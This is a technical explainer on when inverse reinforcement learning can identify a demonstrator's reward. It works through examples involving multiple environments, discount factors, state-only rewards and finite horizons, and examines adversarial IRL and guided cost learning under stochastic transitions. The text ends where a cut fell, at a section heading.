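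Restricting rewards to a particular class can still leave several that explain the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues study a one-dimensional problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards. The policy determines only three of the reward's six coefficients, which leaves three free, including the harmless constant.

For example, let s be a car's distance from the centre of its lane and a the driver's correction, so that the next distance is s + a plus noise. The driver's corrections average −s/2 with a variance of 1, and γ is 0.9. Both of these rewards explain the policy:

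r₁ = −0.5 (a + s/2)²

r₂ = −0.25 a² − 0.153 s²

Under r₁, the driver wants each correction to be half the car's distance from the centre and doesn't care where the car is. Under r₂, the driver dislikes being off-centre and dislikes large corrections. Both rewards explain the behaviour equally well, though r₂ sounds more like a real driver's. They differ by averaged shaping with v(s) = −0.278 s², up to a constant. In a car that responds twice as strongly to steering, the average correction would still be half the distance under r₁, but about 0.37 of it under r₂.

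Regularisation is another way to end up with a single answer. A penalty on the squared weights selects the smallest ones that fit, even when the behaviour doesn't favour them. Return to the pond, where the data show that stepping onto the ice has an average penalty of 6 minutes beyond the travel time. An observer who uses both crossings and soakings as features has one equation for two weights:

w(crossing) + 0.2 w(soaking) = −6

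A very small penalty on the squared reward weights selects about −5.77 per crossing and −1.15 per soaking, so the walker appears to dislike the ice and hardly mind the water. If the observer instead measures soakings in litres, at 10 litres each, the same penalty selects −1.2 per crossing and −24 per soaking. Both answers fit the behaviour here equally well, but on ice that breaks half the time they imply average penalties of about 6.3 and 13.2 minutes per crossing. The prediction for the new pond therefore depends on the units the observer used for the water.

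Such a rule chooses one reward by convention, but it doesn't identify the demonstrator's reward, because nothing in the demonstrations supports the chosen reward over its equivalents. A convention can still be useful for comparing rewards. Skalse and Abate replace each reward with the equivalent one that has the smallest sum of squares, which is unique, so that shaping and redistribution don't count as differences. Identifying the demonstrator's reward requires further support, such as data from a second environment or a justified assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

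## What additional data or assumptions narrow the reward down?

Observing one policy leaves a number v(s) undetermined for each state, because the probability of an action depends on the sum of its immediate reward and the value of what follows. More demonstrations from the same environment give a more precise estimate of that sum, but they don't separate its two parts. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same ambiguity for general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, so a richer state space doesn't separate them either. Separating them requires data in which the future changes while the immediate reward stays the same, or an assumption that restricts the reward.

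### The same reward in two environments

Suppose the demonstrator has the same reward r(s,a) in two environments, which may differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both. Each policy gives an expression for the reward, and the two expressions must be equal:

log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)|s,a] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)|s,a]

With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values v₁ and v₂. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w₁ and w₂ for which

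w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[w₁(s′)|s,a] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[w₂(s′)|s,a] for every s and a

Some pairs of constants always satisfy this. If no other pairs do, Cao and colleagues call the environments value-distinguishing and prove that the two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant.

In the example with states A and B, let switching always work in the first environment and work 80% of the time in the second, with γ = 0.9 in both. The equations for w₁ and w₂ are:

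Stay in A: 0.1 w₁(A) = 0.1 w₂(A)

Stay in B: 0.1 w₁(B) = 0.1 w₂(B)

Switch in A: w₁(A) − 0.9 w₁(B) = 0.82 w₂(A) − 0.72 w₂(B)

Switch in B: w₁(B) − 0.9 w₁(A) = 0.82 w₂(B) − 0.72 w₂(A)

The first two lines make w₁ and w₂ equal. The third then reduces to 0.18 w(A) = 0.18 w(B), and the fourth repeats it, so only a constant remains undetermined.

Now suppose the agent switches half the time when switching always works. When switching works 80% of the time, it switches with probability 0.555 in A and 0.445 in B. Write D₁ and D₂ for v(A) − v(B) in the two environments. Comparing the reward for staying in A with the reward for staying in B, and then the reward for switching in A with the reward for staying there, gives

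0.1 D₁ = −0.22 + 0.1 D₂

0.9 D₁ = 0.22 + 0.72 D₂

so D₁ is 10 and D₂ is 12.2. The agent therefore has the rewards of 0.31, 9.31, −0.69 and −9.69 from the earlier table, up to a constant. An agent that switched half the time in both environments would have D₁ = D₂ = 0 and a constant reward.

Data from two environments can also show that the model is wrong. In this example, the log odds of switching in A and in B must add up to the same total in both environments, because the terms in D cancel. An agent that switched from each state half the time in the first environment and 60% of the time in the second could not have the same reward r(s,a) in both.

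That assumption can fail even when the agent's preferences stay the same. If the model assigns the penalty for a soaking to the step onto the ice, r(gate, ice) changes with the risk that the ice breaks. To use the theorem, the observer has to assign the penalty to the state of being in the water.

### A test that a computer can run

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix. The matrix has one row for each state-action pair and one column for each of the 2n unknown values, and its entries are the coefficients from the equations above. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its rows are linearly independent. In the two-state example, the matrix has rank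 3, as required. For three environments, the required rank is 3n − 1.

The first test used randomly generated transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was 35, or 2 × 18 − 1, for all 100 random seeds. The second test used a 100-cell grid on which a move went to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The rank condition held, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant, even though both environments were stochastic.

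### Changing only the discount factor

If both demonstrators face the same transition probabilities but have different discount factors, the equation for w₁ and w₂ becomes

w₁(s) − w₂(s) = E[γ₁w₁(s′) − γ₂w₂(s′)|s,a]

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the function inside the expectation must have the same average after every action. If only constant functions have that property, the reward is determined up to a constant. This happens exactly when the stacked differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank n − 1.

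Observing behaviour at a different discount factor can help distinguish between rewards. At γ = 0.9, the driver corrects half of the car's distance from the centre of the lane under both rewards. At γ = 0.5, the driver would still correct half the distance under the reward that makes each correction an end in itself. Under the reward that penalises large corrections and being off-centre, the driver would correct only about 32% of it, because most of the benefit of a correction comes later.

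Cao and colleagues tested this in the random environment where six fitting runs had failed to recover the true reward from a single policy with a discount factor of 0.95. When they added the policy of an agent with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.25, all six runs recovered the reward up to a constant. The remaining numerical errors were about a tenth as large as before.

An observer rarely knows how patient people are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) treats the discount factors as unknown and searches over them in steps of 0.01. In the domains as designed, only the true discount factors allowed any reward to reproduce the policies. But in a toy domain with two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors led to a reward that fitted perfectly and was unique up to a constant. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks even though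 they were unique, with errors above 0.5 on the paper's measure.

Two demonstrators with the same reward, environment and discount factor have the same soft-optimal policy, so the second doesn't narrow the reward down further. The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues doesn't use the soft-optimal model, and in its setting imperfect demonstrators can narrow the set of possible rewards if the observer knows an upper limit on how far each one falls short of optimal. A new demonstrator is certain to rule out some rewards if this limit is less than the share of time spent on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time on new pairs, the limit must be below 0.002 to guarantee this, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1.

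### What no number of environments reveals

Some state variables, such as the weather, change independently of what the agent does. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of environments can determine the reward. Adding any function c(weather) to the reward raises every policy's return by the same amount from a given starting state, so behaviour does not change in any environment. For example, a walker's choice of route may show that they dislike wet paths on rainy days, but not whether they like rain.

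The undetermined part of the reward often doesn't matter for predicting behaviour. If the new environment also leaves the weather beyond the agent's control, c(weather) won't affect behaviour there either. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for prediction, which is a weaker goal than recovering the reward. The test checks whether every reward that fits the observed environments leads to the same policy in a new one. In a 400-state grid with wind, four demonstrators under different wind distributions were enough to predict behaviour under a new distribution, although the reward remained undetermined.

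They also studied a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity. Two environments with different amounts of productivity noise gave a rank of 552, but 799 was needed. This leaves 248 free numbers, including the constant. Only 20 of these come from adding a function of productivity alone to the reward. The two environments nevertheless passed the prediction test for a third with much more noise.

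Restricting the reward to a few features removed the ambiguity. For linear rewards, the unknowns are the 2n values and d feature weights, and the equations also require the reward to equal the weighted sum of the features. If the features can't express a constant reward, the matrix must have rank 2n + d to determine the weights exactly. If they can, rank 2n + d − 1 is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The firm's true reward combines sales, remaining capital and investment. With these three features, the rank was 803, or 2 × 400 + 3, and the fitted reward was correct. However, the test supplied exactly the right features, which an analyst of a real firm would have to guess.

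### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward depends on the state but not on the action, one environment can be enough. Write the expression for the reward once for action a and once for action b, and subtract. The reward and v(s) both cancel, leaving

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ (E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,b])

Each difference in log probability now measures a difference in expected next-state value. Suppose that switching always works in the two-state example and that the agent chooses A as its next state 71% of the time from either state. The log odds are 0.9, so 0.9 × (v(A) − v(B)) = 0.9 and the values differ by 1. Substituting this into the expression for the reward shows that A is worth 1 more than B per visit.

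These equations may have no solution. An agent that stays put 71% of the time in both states would have to value A above B when in A, and B above A when in B. No state-only reward explains that, so such behaviour would refute the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Finding a solution wouldn't confirm the assumption, because rewards that depend on the action fit the same behaviour equally well.

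Cao and colleagues show that a solution, when one exists, is unique up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions whose expected next value in each state is the same for every action. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is the same condition as for two discount factors.

With deterministic transitions, one can check the condition on the graph of transitions between states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if both are linked to a third state. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Cao and colleagues presented this result to clarify a 2018 theorem about adversarial IRL, which had left the role of the actions unclear. With random transitions, linking all states is enough if the actions in each state also produce at least as many linearly independent distributions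 over next states as there are possible next states. Deterministic transitions always meet this requirement, because each possible next state has its own action.

Amin and Singh had already shown that observing exactly optimal demonstrators in several well-chosen environments determines a state-only reward up to an additive constant and a scale factor.

### Does randomness help or hurt?

Randomness can hide information about the reward by making the outcomes of different actions more alike. Suppose the March walker can cross the ice at two places that are otherwise equally good, and the ice breaks one time in five at each. The walker uses them equally often, however much worse the water is than the hut, so the observer can't learn how much worse it is from the choice between them. If the ice at the second place breaks only one time in ten, the log odds of choosing that place are 0.1 × (V(hut)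 − V(water)), and the observer can solve for the difference.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. One state's reward is 10 higher than the rest, but no action makes reaching that state more likely, so the agent acts uniformly at random, as it would with a constant reward.

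Randomness can also make an unidentifiable reward identifiable. Consider a machine with states A and B and two buttons, both of which always switch the state. The reward depends only on the state. Since the buttons do the same thing, the agent presses them equally often, and the observer can't tell which state it prefers. Now let one button develop a fault, so that it fails to switch the state one time in five. In A, the log odds of pressing the reliable button become

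0.9 × 0.2 × (v(B) − v(A))

and the preference shows. If both buttons fail one time in five, the two actions are again identical and the information disappears.

The signal from the faulty button is weak. If B earns 1 more than A, the agent in A presses the reliable button 52.6% of the time. An observer would need roughly 1,500 recorded choices in A for that 2.6-point difference from 50% to equal two standard errors.

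### A known deadline

With a finite horizon, an agent whose reward stays the same still changes its behaviour as time runs out, which gives the observer something like a second environment. The two-state agent with reliable switching and rewards of 9.31 for leaving A and 0.31 for staying there switched half the time when it had no deadline. With one decision left, only the immediate reward matters, so the odds of leaving are e⁹, or about 8,100 to one. One decision earlier, it again leaves half the time. An indifferent agent would leave half the time at both decisions, so the last decision distinguishes the two agents.

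The observer can work backwards from this, first inferring from the last decision that switching in A earns 9 more than staying. If D is the value of A minus the value of B at the last decision, the log odds at the decision before are 0 = 9 − 0.9D, so D is 10. The reward at the last decision is log π(a|s) + V(s), so D fixes all four rewards up to a constant.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues studied when behavior determines the reward, assuming deterministic transitions and a single start state. They draw a graph of state-action pairs, with an arrow from each pair to every pair that can follow it. If some starting pair leads to every pair in exactly T₀ steps, a horizon of at least 2T₀ steps determines the reward up to a constant. When every pair can eventually reach every other, some horizon suffices if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length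 of every loop. A single action that leaves the state unchanged makes such a graph aperiodic, so they advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences to build a maze where the mouse can stand still. In a periodic graph, the observer can't detect a bonus at one point in the cycle if a later penalty cancels it.

Their paper left open whether random environments can ever meet the standard. Cao and colleagues answered this in a revision of their own paper, with a general condition that doesn't require determinism. Every state must be possible at the last decision, and the available action sequences must produce n linearly independent lists of expected discounted visits to the n states. The agent's reward after the last decision must also be known.

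For the two-state example with 80% switching, two decisions starting in A are enough. Staying gives 1.9 expected visits to A and 0 to B, while switching gives 1.18 and 0.72, and these two pairs are linearly independent. For the machine with two equally faulty buttons, both actions give 1.18 and 0.72, so the condition fails at this horizon and every longer one, even though the machine can reach every state and isn't periodic. Aperiodicity is therefore not enough when transitions are random. It is enough if every state also has as many linearly independent outcome distributions as possible next states, which is the same requirement as for state-only rewards.

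A deadline helps only if the reward stays constant, because the ambiguity returns if the reward may change freely at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) allow the reward to change but look for the one that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm starts at the deadline and extends a constant reward backwards until no constant reward fits, then begins a new interval. They prove that it finds the smallest number of changes in polynomial time. However, several rewards may have that number of changes, and the true reward may change more often. For rewards built from a few unknown features, they minimise the number of features approximately, since the exact problem is hard.

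### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice met the same ambiguity before machine learning researchers did. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. A common remedy in economics is to choose a reference action, such as doing nothing, and set its reward to zero in every state. The expression for the reward then gives one equation per state:

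v(s) = γ E[v(s′)|s,a₀] − log π(a₀|s)

where a₀ is the reference action. With γ below 1, these equations have exactly one solution, whether or not transitions are random. The value v(s) is the expected discounted total of −log π(a₀|s) along a run in which the agent always takes a₀. Once v is known, so are the rewards of all the other actions.

This remedy relies on an assumption that can be wrong without anyone noticing. In the two-state example with reliable switching, if staying is the reference action, the uniform policy implies that switching also earns zero, so the fitted reward is constant. If the agent's true rewards for switching are 9.31 and −9.69, staying earns 1 more in A than in B, and the assumption is false. The fitted model still reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, but when switching becomes unreliable, it predicts that the agent will switch out of A 50% of the time instead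 of 55.5%.

Such errors matter in economics because analysts want to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had varied too little for historical data to show what a cut would do. Economists inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used those preferences to simulate the effects of lower taxes. The data leave part of the reward undetermined, and if a new policy changes how that part affects choices, the forecast depends on it.

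### When the condition barely holds

A rank condition either holds or fails, but the accuracy of an estimate changes gradually. In the two-state example, let switching always work in the first environment and work with probability p in the second. If ℓ is the log odds of switching in A in the second environment, and the log odds in B are −ℓ, then

D₁ = ℓ (1 + 9p) / (0.9 (1 − p))

As p approaches 1, the environments become identical and any error in ℓ grows without limit. Suppose the observer's estimate of ℓ is off by 0.01, which changes the probability of switching by about a quarter of a percentage point:

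| Success rate in the second environment | Error in D₁, whose true value is 10 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.46 |
| 95% | 2.1 |
| 99% | 11 |

All four pairs of environments pass the rank test, but with the last pair, a tiny error in the observed policy can make the recovered reward entirely wrong. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches different inputs, and the smallest is always zero here because of the constant. The ratio is about 170 when the success rate is 80% and about 4,000 when it is 99%.

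Errors in the transition probabilities cause a related problem, since a small error can make a matrix appear to have full rank when it doesn't. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true matrix passes the test if the second smallest singular value of the estimated one exceeds

ε × √(2k) × max(γ₁, γ₂)

where k is the number of actions and ε limits the error in each transition matrix. (They print "eigenvalue", but the matrix generally isn't square.) With estimated success rates of 100% and 80%, the singular value is 0.0147, so the guarantee requires each rate to be accurate to about 0.4 percentage points. This is much stricter than necessary, because the condition actually fails only if the two rates are equal. The error in the estimated transition matrices falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

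If the rank condition fails outright, more data can't make up for it. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which studies players who respond to one another, notes that the bound on the reward error may then never shrink to zero. It instead looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same responses as the true one. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a single environment and uses least squares to select one of the rewards that fit. It proves how quickly an estimate approaches the selected reward as data accumulate, but this reward may not be the demonstrator's.

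## Do methods that work without a known model still assume determinism?

So far the observer has either known the transition probabilities or estimated them. Nobody can write down these probabilities for a robot arm that pours almonds from a cup, but an engineer can run the arm and record what happens. Learning from such samples doesn't require deterministic transitions, but some methods save computation with shortcuts that assume them.

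### The causal gradient needs only samples

The gradient of the MCE likelihood is an average over the demonstrations minus the same average over runs of the soft-optimal policy. One can estimate the second average by running that policy in the real environment. The environment produces each outcome with the right frequency, so the calculation doesn't use T.

An agent can also learn the soft-optimal policy from samples. The soft Bellman recursion takes a plain average of the next state's value, so the agent can estimate that average without bias from the next states it observes. With the weights from the worked run at the pond, V is 0 at the hut and −3.47 in the water. An agent that crosses the ice ten times and falls in twice gets the average the recursion requires, −0.69, without knowing that the ice breaks one time in five.

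The difficulty is that every change to the reward requires computing a new policy. The best-known methods of 2016 and 2017 were designed to reduce this computation. Gleave and Toyer call two of them "dynamics-free" and assume deterministic transitions throughout their description of both.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, started from the trajectory formula exp(R(τ))/Z, writing costs instead of rewards. Their method estimates Z by importance sampling, which uses draws from one distribution to compute averages under another. If a sampling policy produces trajectory τ with probability q(τ), then

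Z = Σ exp(R(τ)) = Σ q(τ) × exp(R(τ))/q(τ) = E_q[w(τ)], where w(τ) = exp(R(τ))/q(τ)

The model's term in the gradient becomes a weighted average over the sampled trajectories, Σ w(τ) ∇R(τ) / Σ w(τ). Trajectories that are more probable under the formula than under the sampler get larger weights.

When transitions are random, q(τ) contains transition probabilities that the observer doesn't know. They drop out if the target distribution contains them too:

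w(τ) = [P₀ ∏ T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × exp(R(τ))] / [P₀ ∏ T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ)] = exp(R(τ)) / ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ)

The observer can compute everything on the right-hand side. Snoswell and colleagues use this to adapt relative entropy IRL into a model-free version of MaxEnt IRL. But this version now estimates the dynamics-weighted formula, and more samples only bring the estimate closer to that formula. In the example where 40% of demonstrations took the shortcut, the method would value the bad outcome at 0.71 instead of 0.19, however many runs it used.

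*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* notes in a footnote that its trajectory formula assumes deterministic transitions. It says the analysis largely carries over to random transitions, because their probabilities don't depend on the reward and so cancel from every likelihood ratio. The probabilities do cancel, but under the causal model the ratios still contain the luck term, which depends on the reward.

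Luck also explains an odd feature of guided cost learning in random environments. Importance sampling is noisy if the sampler rarely visits the trajectories that matter, so Finn and colleagues retrain the sampler after each change to the reward. The ideal sampler is the policy closest to the target in KL divergence, which is the soft-optimal policy. Substituting that policy's action probabilities into the weight gives

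w(τ) = exp(V₀(s₀) + luck)

Here are the consequences at the pond, with the common factor exp(V₀(s₀)) left out:

| Run | Share of the soft-optimal policy's runs | Luck | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woods or field | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Ice, stays dry | 0.40 | +0.69 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Ice, gets wet | 0.10 | −2.77 | 1/16 | 0.005 |

The sampler has found the right policy, but the weights distort the average over its runs. A plain average would give the causal gradient. Finn and colleagues warn against dropping the weights, because the likelihood estimate is inconsistent without them and their tests without weights failed to recover good costs. That advice is sound while the sampler is imperfect. With deterministic transitions, keeping the weights is harmless even once the sampler is perfect, because luck is zero and all the weights are equal. With random transitions,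 the weights correct the sampler's errors but also give lucky runs more influence.

Their robot experiments show why the method mattered, though they don't address this problem. A PR2 robot learned each task from 25 to 30 human demonstrations, with a neural network as the cost function. It placed a dish in a rack on every attempt, whereas relative entropy IRL, which doesn't adapt its sampler, never succeeded. The robot's success rate at pouring almonds into a cup was 84.7% with the method, compared with 10% with relative entropy IRL. But when the researchers trained a new policy from scratch on the learned pouring cost, success fell to 34%. They concluded that for complex skills the cost tended to explain the demonstrations only locally.

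### Classifying trajectories, then single actions

Generative adversarial networks train two models against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real data. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks* and so on showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to such a network if the discriminator has the form

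D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ))

The trajectory formula is therefore built into the classifier. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) implemented this version in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It worked poorly for a different reason: a classifier of whole trajectories easily overfits. On a simulated four-legged "ant", it scored 461, while the expert scored 1,538.

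Their own method, adversarial IRL, classifies single state-action pairs:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

where π is the policy being trained and f is a learned function. To see what f converges to, let ρ_E(s,a) be the frequency of a pair in the demonstrations and ρ_π(s,a) its frequency in the policy's runs. The best possible classifier outputs ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Setting D equal to this and solving for f gives

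f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s))

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The last term vanishes once the learner visits each state as often as the demonstrator does. What remains is log π_E(a|s), which for a soft-optimal demonstrator equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the soft advantage.

Neither this derivation nor the training of the policy assumes determinism. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s), so the policy maximises f plus causal entropy. When f is log π_E, the optimal policy is π_E. For imitation, this form of adversarial IRL therefore has the correct solution under random transitions too, though training isn't guaranteed to reach it.

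The accompanying theory is less consistent. Fu and colleagues say that they work in the maximum causal entropy framework, then write the likelihood as the dynamics-weighted formula, a mismatch that Wantlin and colleagues repeated in 2026. Gleave and Toyer give a narrower justification. They prove that a discriminator update follows the likelihood gradient in undiscounted, deterministic problems, provided that f is already the soft advantage for the current reward. In fact, this result doesn't need determinism. If f = log π_θ and the policy is π_θ, the discriminator's update is half of

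E_demo[Σ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)] − E_θ[Σ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)]

The first average is the gradient of the action log-likelihood under any dynamics, and the second is zero because action probabilities add up to 1. This result depends on the proviso that f is a soft advantage, but Gleave and Toyer note that f may never be one during training.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

Because log π_E may not carry over to other environments, Fu and colleagues split f into a state-only reward g and a shaping term h:

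f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

If the true reward r depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form. Setting the two equal and rearranging,

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side depends only on s, so V − h must take the same value at every state that can follow s. Fu and colleagues call the dynamics decomposable if all states are linked through shared predecessors. In that case, h equals V and g equals r, each up to a constant.

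Decomposability can fail in ordinary problems. Gleave and Toyer describe a grid coloured like a checkerboard, where every move leads to a neighbouring cell of the other colour, so no link joins white cells to black ones. Adding an action that keeps the agent in place links all the cells. They couldn't determine whether standard robot simulators or Atari games meet the condition.

Fu and colleagues state a more general theorem that does not require determinism. According to this theorem, a state-only reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy in one decomposable environment is correct in all of them. The machine with two equally faulty buttons is a counterexample. Each state can lead to itself or the other, so all states are linked. But the buttons have the same effect, so every state-only reward produces the same behaviour. The proof assumes that potentials must be equal at all successor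 states, but random transitions only require their averages to be equal.

The split itself also fails when transitions are random. The soft advantage contains the expected value of the next state, while the discriminator sees only the state that occurred. Consider a version of the two-state example in which being in A earns 1 more than being in B, and γ is 0.9. The agent aims for A or B at each step, and reaches its target 80% of the time. The values of A and B then differ by 1, the log odds of aiming for A are 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the agent aims for A 63% of the time. The last column shows what the discriminator computes even when g and h are exactly right:

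| Aims for | Reaches | log π(a\|s) | r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | −0.46 | −0.28 |
| A | B | −0.46 | −1.18 |
| B | A | −1.00 | −0.28 |
| B | B | −1.00 | −1.18 |

The third and fourth columns should match, but the third depends only on the action and the fourth only on the outcome. Gleave and Toyer point out that this is why a function of the two states may not be able to equal the soft advantage.

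Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a "single-sample estimate" of the advantage in stochastic environments. The estimate is unbiased because the difference between the columns is luck, which averages to zero after each action. But the discriminator passes f through a non-linear function and fits it to individual transitions, so the errors don't simply cancel. If the learner already has the demonstrator's exact policy, the best-fitting discriminator of this form gives a difference between A and B of about 0.35 instead of 1. Further training on that discriminator's output would move the policy towards aiming for A only 55% of the time, so training can't settle on the correct policy.

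Letting g depend on the action would restore the fit, with g = log π(a|s) and h constant, but would also undo the separation. A better repair is to replace the observed next value with its average:

f(s,a) = g(s) + γE[h(s′)|s,a] − h(s)

In the example, this version recovers the difference of 1 exactly. The learner can compute the average from a learned transition model or estimate it by regressing observed values of h(s′) on the state and action. Either way, it must estimate something about the dynamics, and errors in that estimate affect the reward. Even with an exact average, the reward is unique only under the general conditions for state-only rewards. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer similarly suggested deriving a sample-based algorithm directly from MCE IRL, which they expected to be more stable than the existing approximations.

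### What the transfer experiments tested

Fu and colleagues tested whether their learned rewards still worked when the dynamics changed. In one task, a simulated ant learned to run, and they then disabled and shrank two of its legs. With the damaged body, a policy trained on the learned state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy transferred directly from the undamaged ant scored −59, and policies trained on rewards learned by classifying trajectories scored about −44. In a maze with a moved wall, only the state-only version of adversarial IRL reached the goal consistently.

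These results show that separating reward from shaping can work well when the state and action determine the next state, as they do in the standard simulators. However, restricting the reward to depend only on the state cut the score from 1,840 to 892 on Half-Cheetah, a running task in which the dynamics did not change.

One experiment may have used stochastic transitions. Its environments had 16 states, four actions, randomly drawn transition matrices and a reward of 1 in a single state. The state-only version recovered the reward and performed optimally under a new transition matrix, where the state-action version barely beat random choice. Fu and colleagues don't report how unpredictable the transitions were, and they show the recovered reward as a colour map. If the matrices were stochastic, this is evidence that the method can succeed where its theorem doesn't apply. But a reward that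 was too small, like the 0.35 in the two-state example, would still single out the right state and could lead to the right policy.

### Imitation without a reward

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* does not use the trajectory formula. It starts from MCE IRL with general transition probabilities and derives which policy results from inferring a cost function and then planning with it. If the cost can be any function of state and action, with no penalty on its complexity, this policy has the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator, meaning the same discounted frequency of every state-action pair. An algorithm can therefore match occupancy measures directly, without inferring a cost function.

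The practical algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and trains the policy to make them harder to distinguish. Both sets of pairs come from the real environment, so random transitions affect them equally. When the learner succeeds, the classifier outputs 1/2 for every pair and therefore can't serve as a reward. Adversarial IRL includes the policy's action probability π(a|s) in the classifier's formula, alongside a learned function f, so f still holds information about the reward when the output is 1/2.

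Causal entropy justifies this method but hardly affected its results. In the experiments, the entropy term had a weight of zero on every task except Reacher, where a weight of 0.001 gave a small but statistically significant improvement. The small effect makes sense because entropy serves to choose among the many policies that match a few features. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so matching it completely already determines the policy.

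On the harder physics simulations, the algorithm almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. On the humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60%. It needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert on the true reward did. When there are few demonstrations from a stochastic environment, it has the same weakness as matching recorded features, because it treats chance outcomes in the demonstrations as behaviour to imitate.

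### Writing text one token at a time

A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the transitions are deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text has only one result. The randomness in sampling comes from the policy. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* cites autoregressive models, which produce a sequence one element at a time, as generators whose probabilities can be computed. For a language model, the importance weights in guided cost learning therefore involve no unknown dynamics.

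If the writer is soft-optimal and undiscounted, and replies have a maximum length, the trajectory formula is therefore exact for each prompt:

P(reply|prompt) = exp(R(reply)) / Z(prompt)

Each prompt is a separate start state, so it needs its own Z.

The formula doesn't show how the reward is spread over the tokens. The only state that can lead directly to a given text is the same text without its last token. Two texts are therefore linked only if they differ only in their last token, so text generation is far from decomposable. Adversarial IRL's theorem can't be used to separate reward from shaping here, even though every transition is deterministic.

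A conversation is different, because a user's reply is a random transition from the assistant's point of view. Suppose an assistant can answer at once, for a total reward of 1, or ask a clarifying question. Half of users reply to the question, for a total reward of 2, and the other half leave, for a total reward of 0. Both choices have an expected reward of 1, so a soft-optimal assistant asks half the time. Under the dynamics-weighted formula, the assistant asks 61% of the time, and 88% of the users it asks reply.

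External tools can also make transitions stochastic. A calculator that always returns the same result for the same input keeps them deterministic, but a web search whose results vary does not. In both cases, the likelihood should count only the assistant's own tokens as actions. Counting the whole transcript would treat the user's replies and the search results as the assistant's choices.

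## What does the model assume about the demonstrator?

Methods that learn from sampled runs never write down the transition probabilities, but they still assume that the demonstrator knew them. Rawat and Rust make this point about model-free IRL and use the economists' name for the assumption, rational expectations. It is one of four assumptions that MCE IRL makes about the demonstrator, and each has its place in the soft Bellman recursion:

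Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a))

The T in the first line is the demonstrator's forecast of the next state, which the observer assumes is correct. The plain average over next states means the demonstrator is risk-neutral. The term γV(s′) means the demonstrator plans over the whole horizon and discounts at a constant rate. The second line sets how random the demonstrator's choices are, to the same degree in every state.

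People often depart from this description. Skalse and Abate cite decades of research finding that people are sensitive to risk and discount hyperbolically, meaning they are most impatient over short delays. They also cite 2021 work by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models.

### The same probabilities from private shocks

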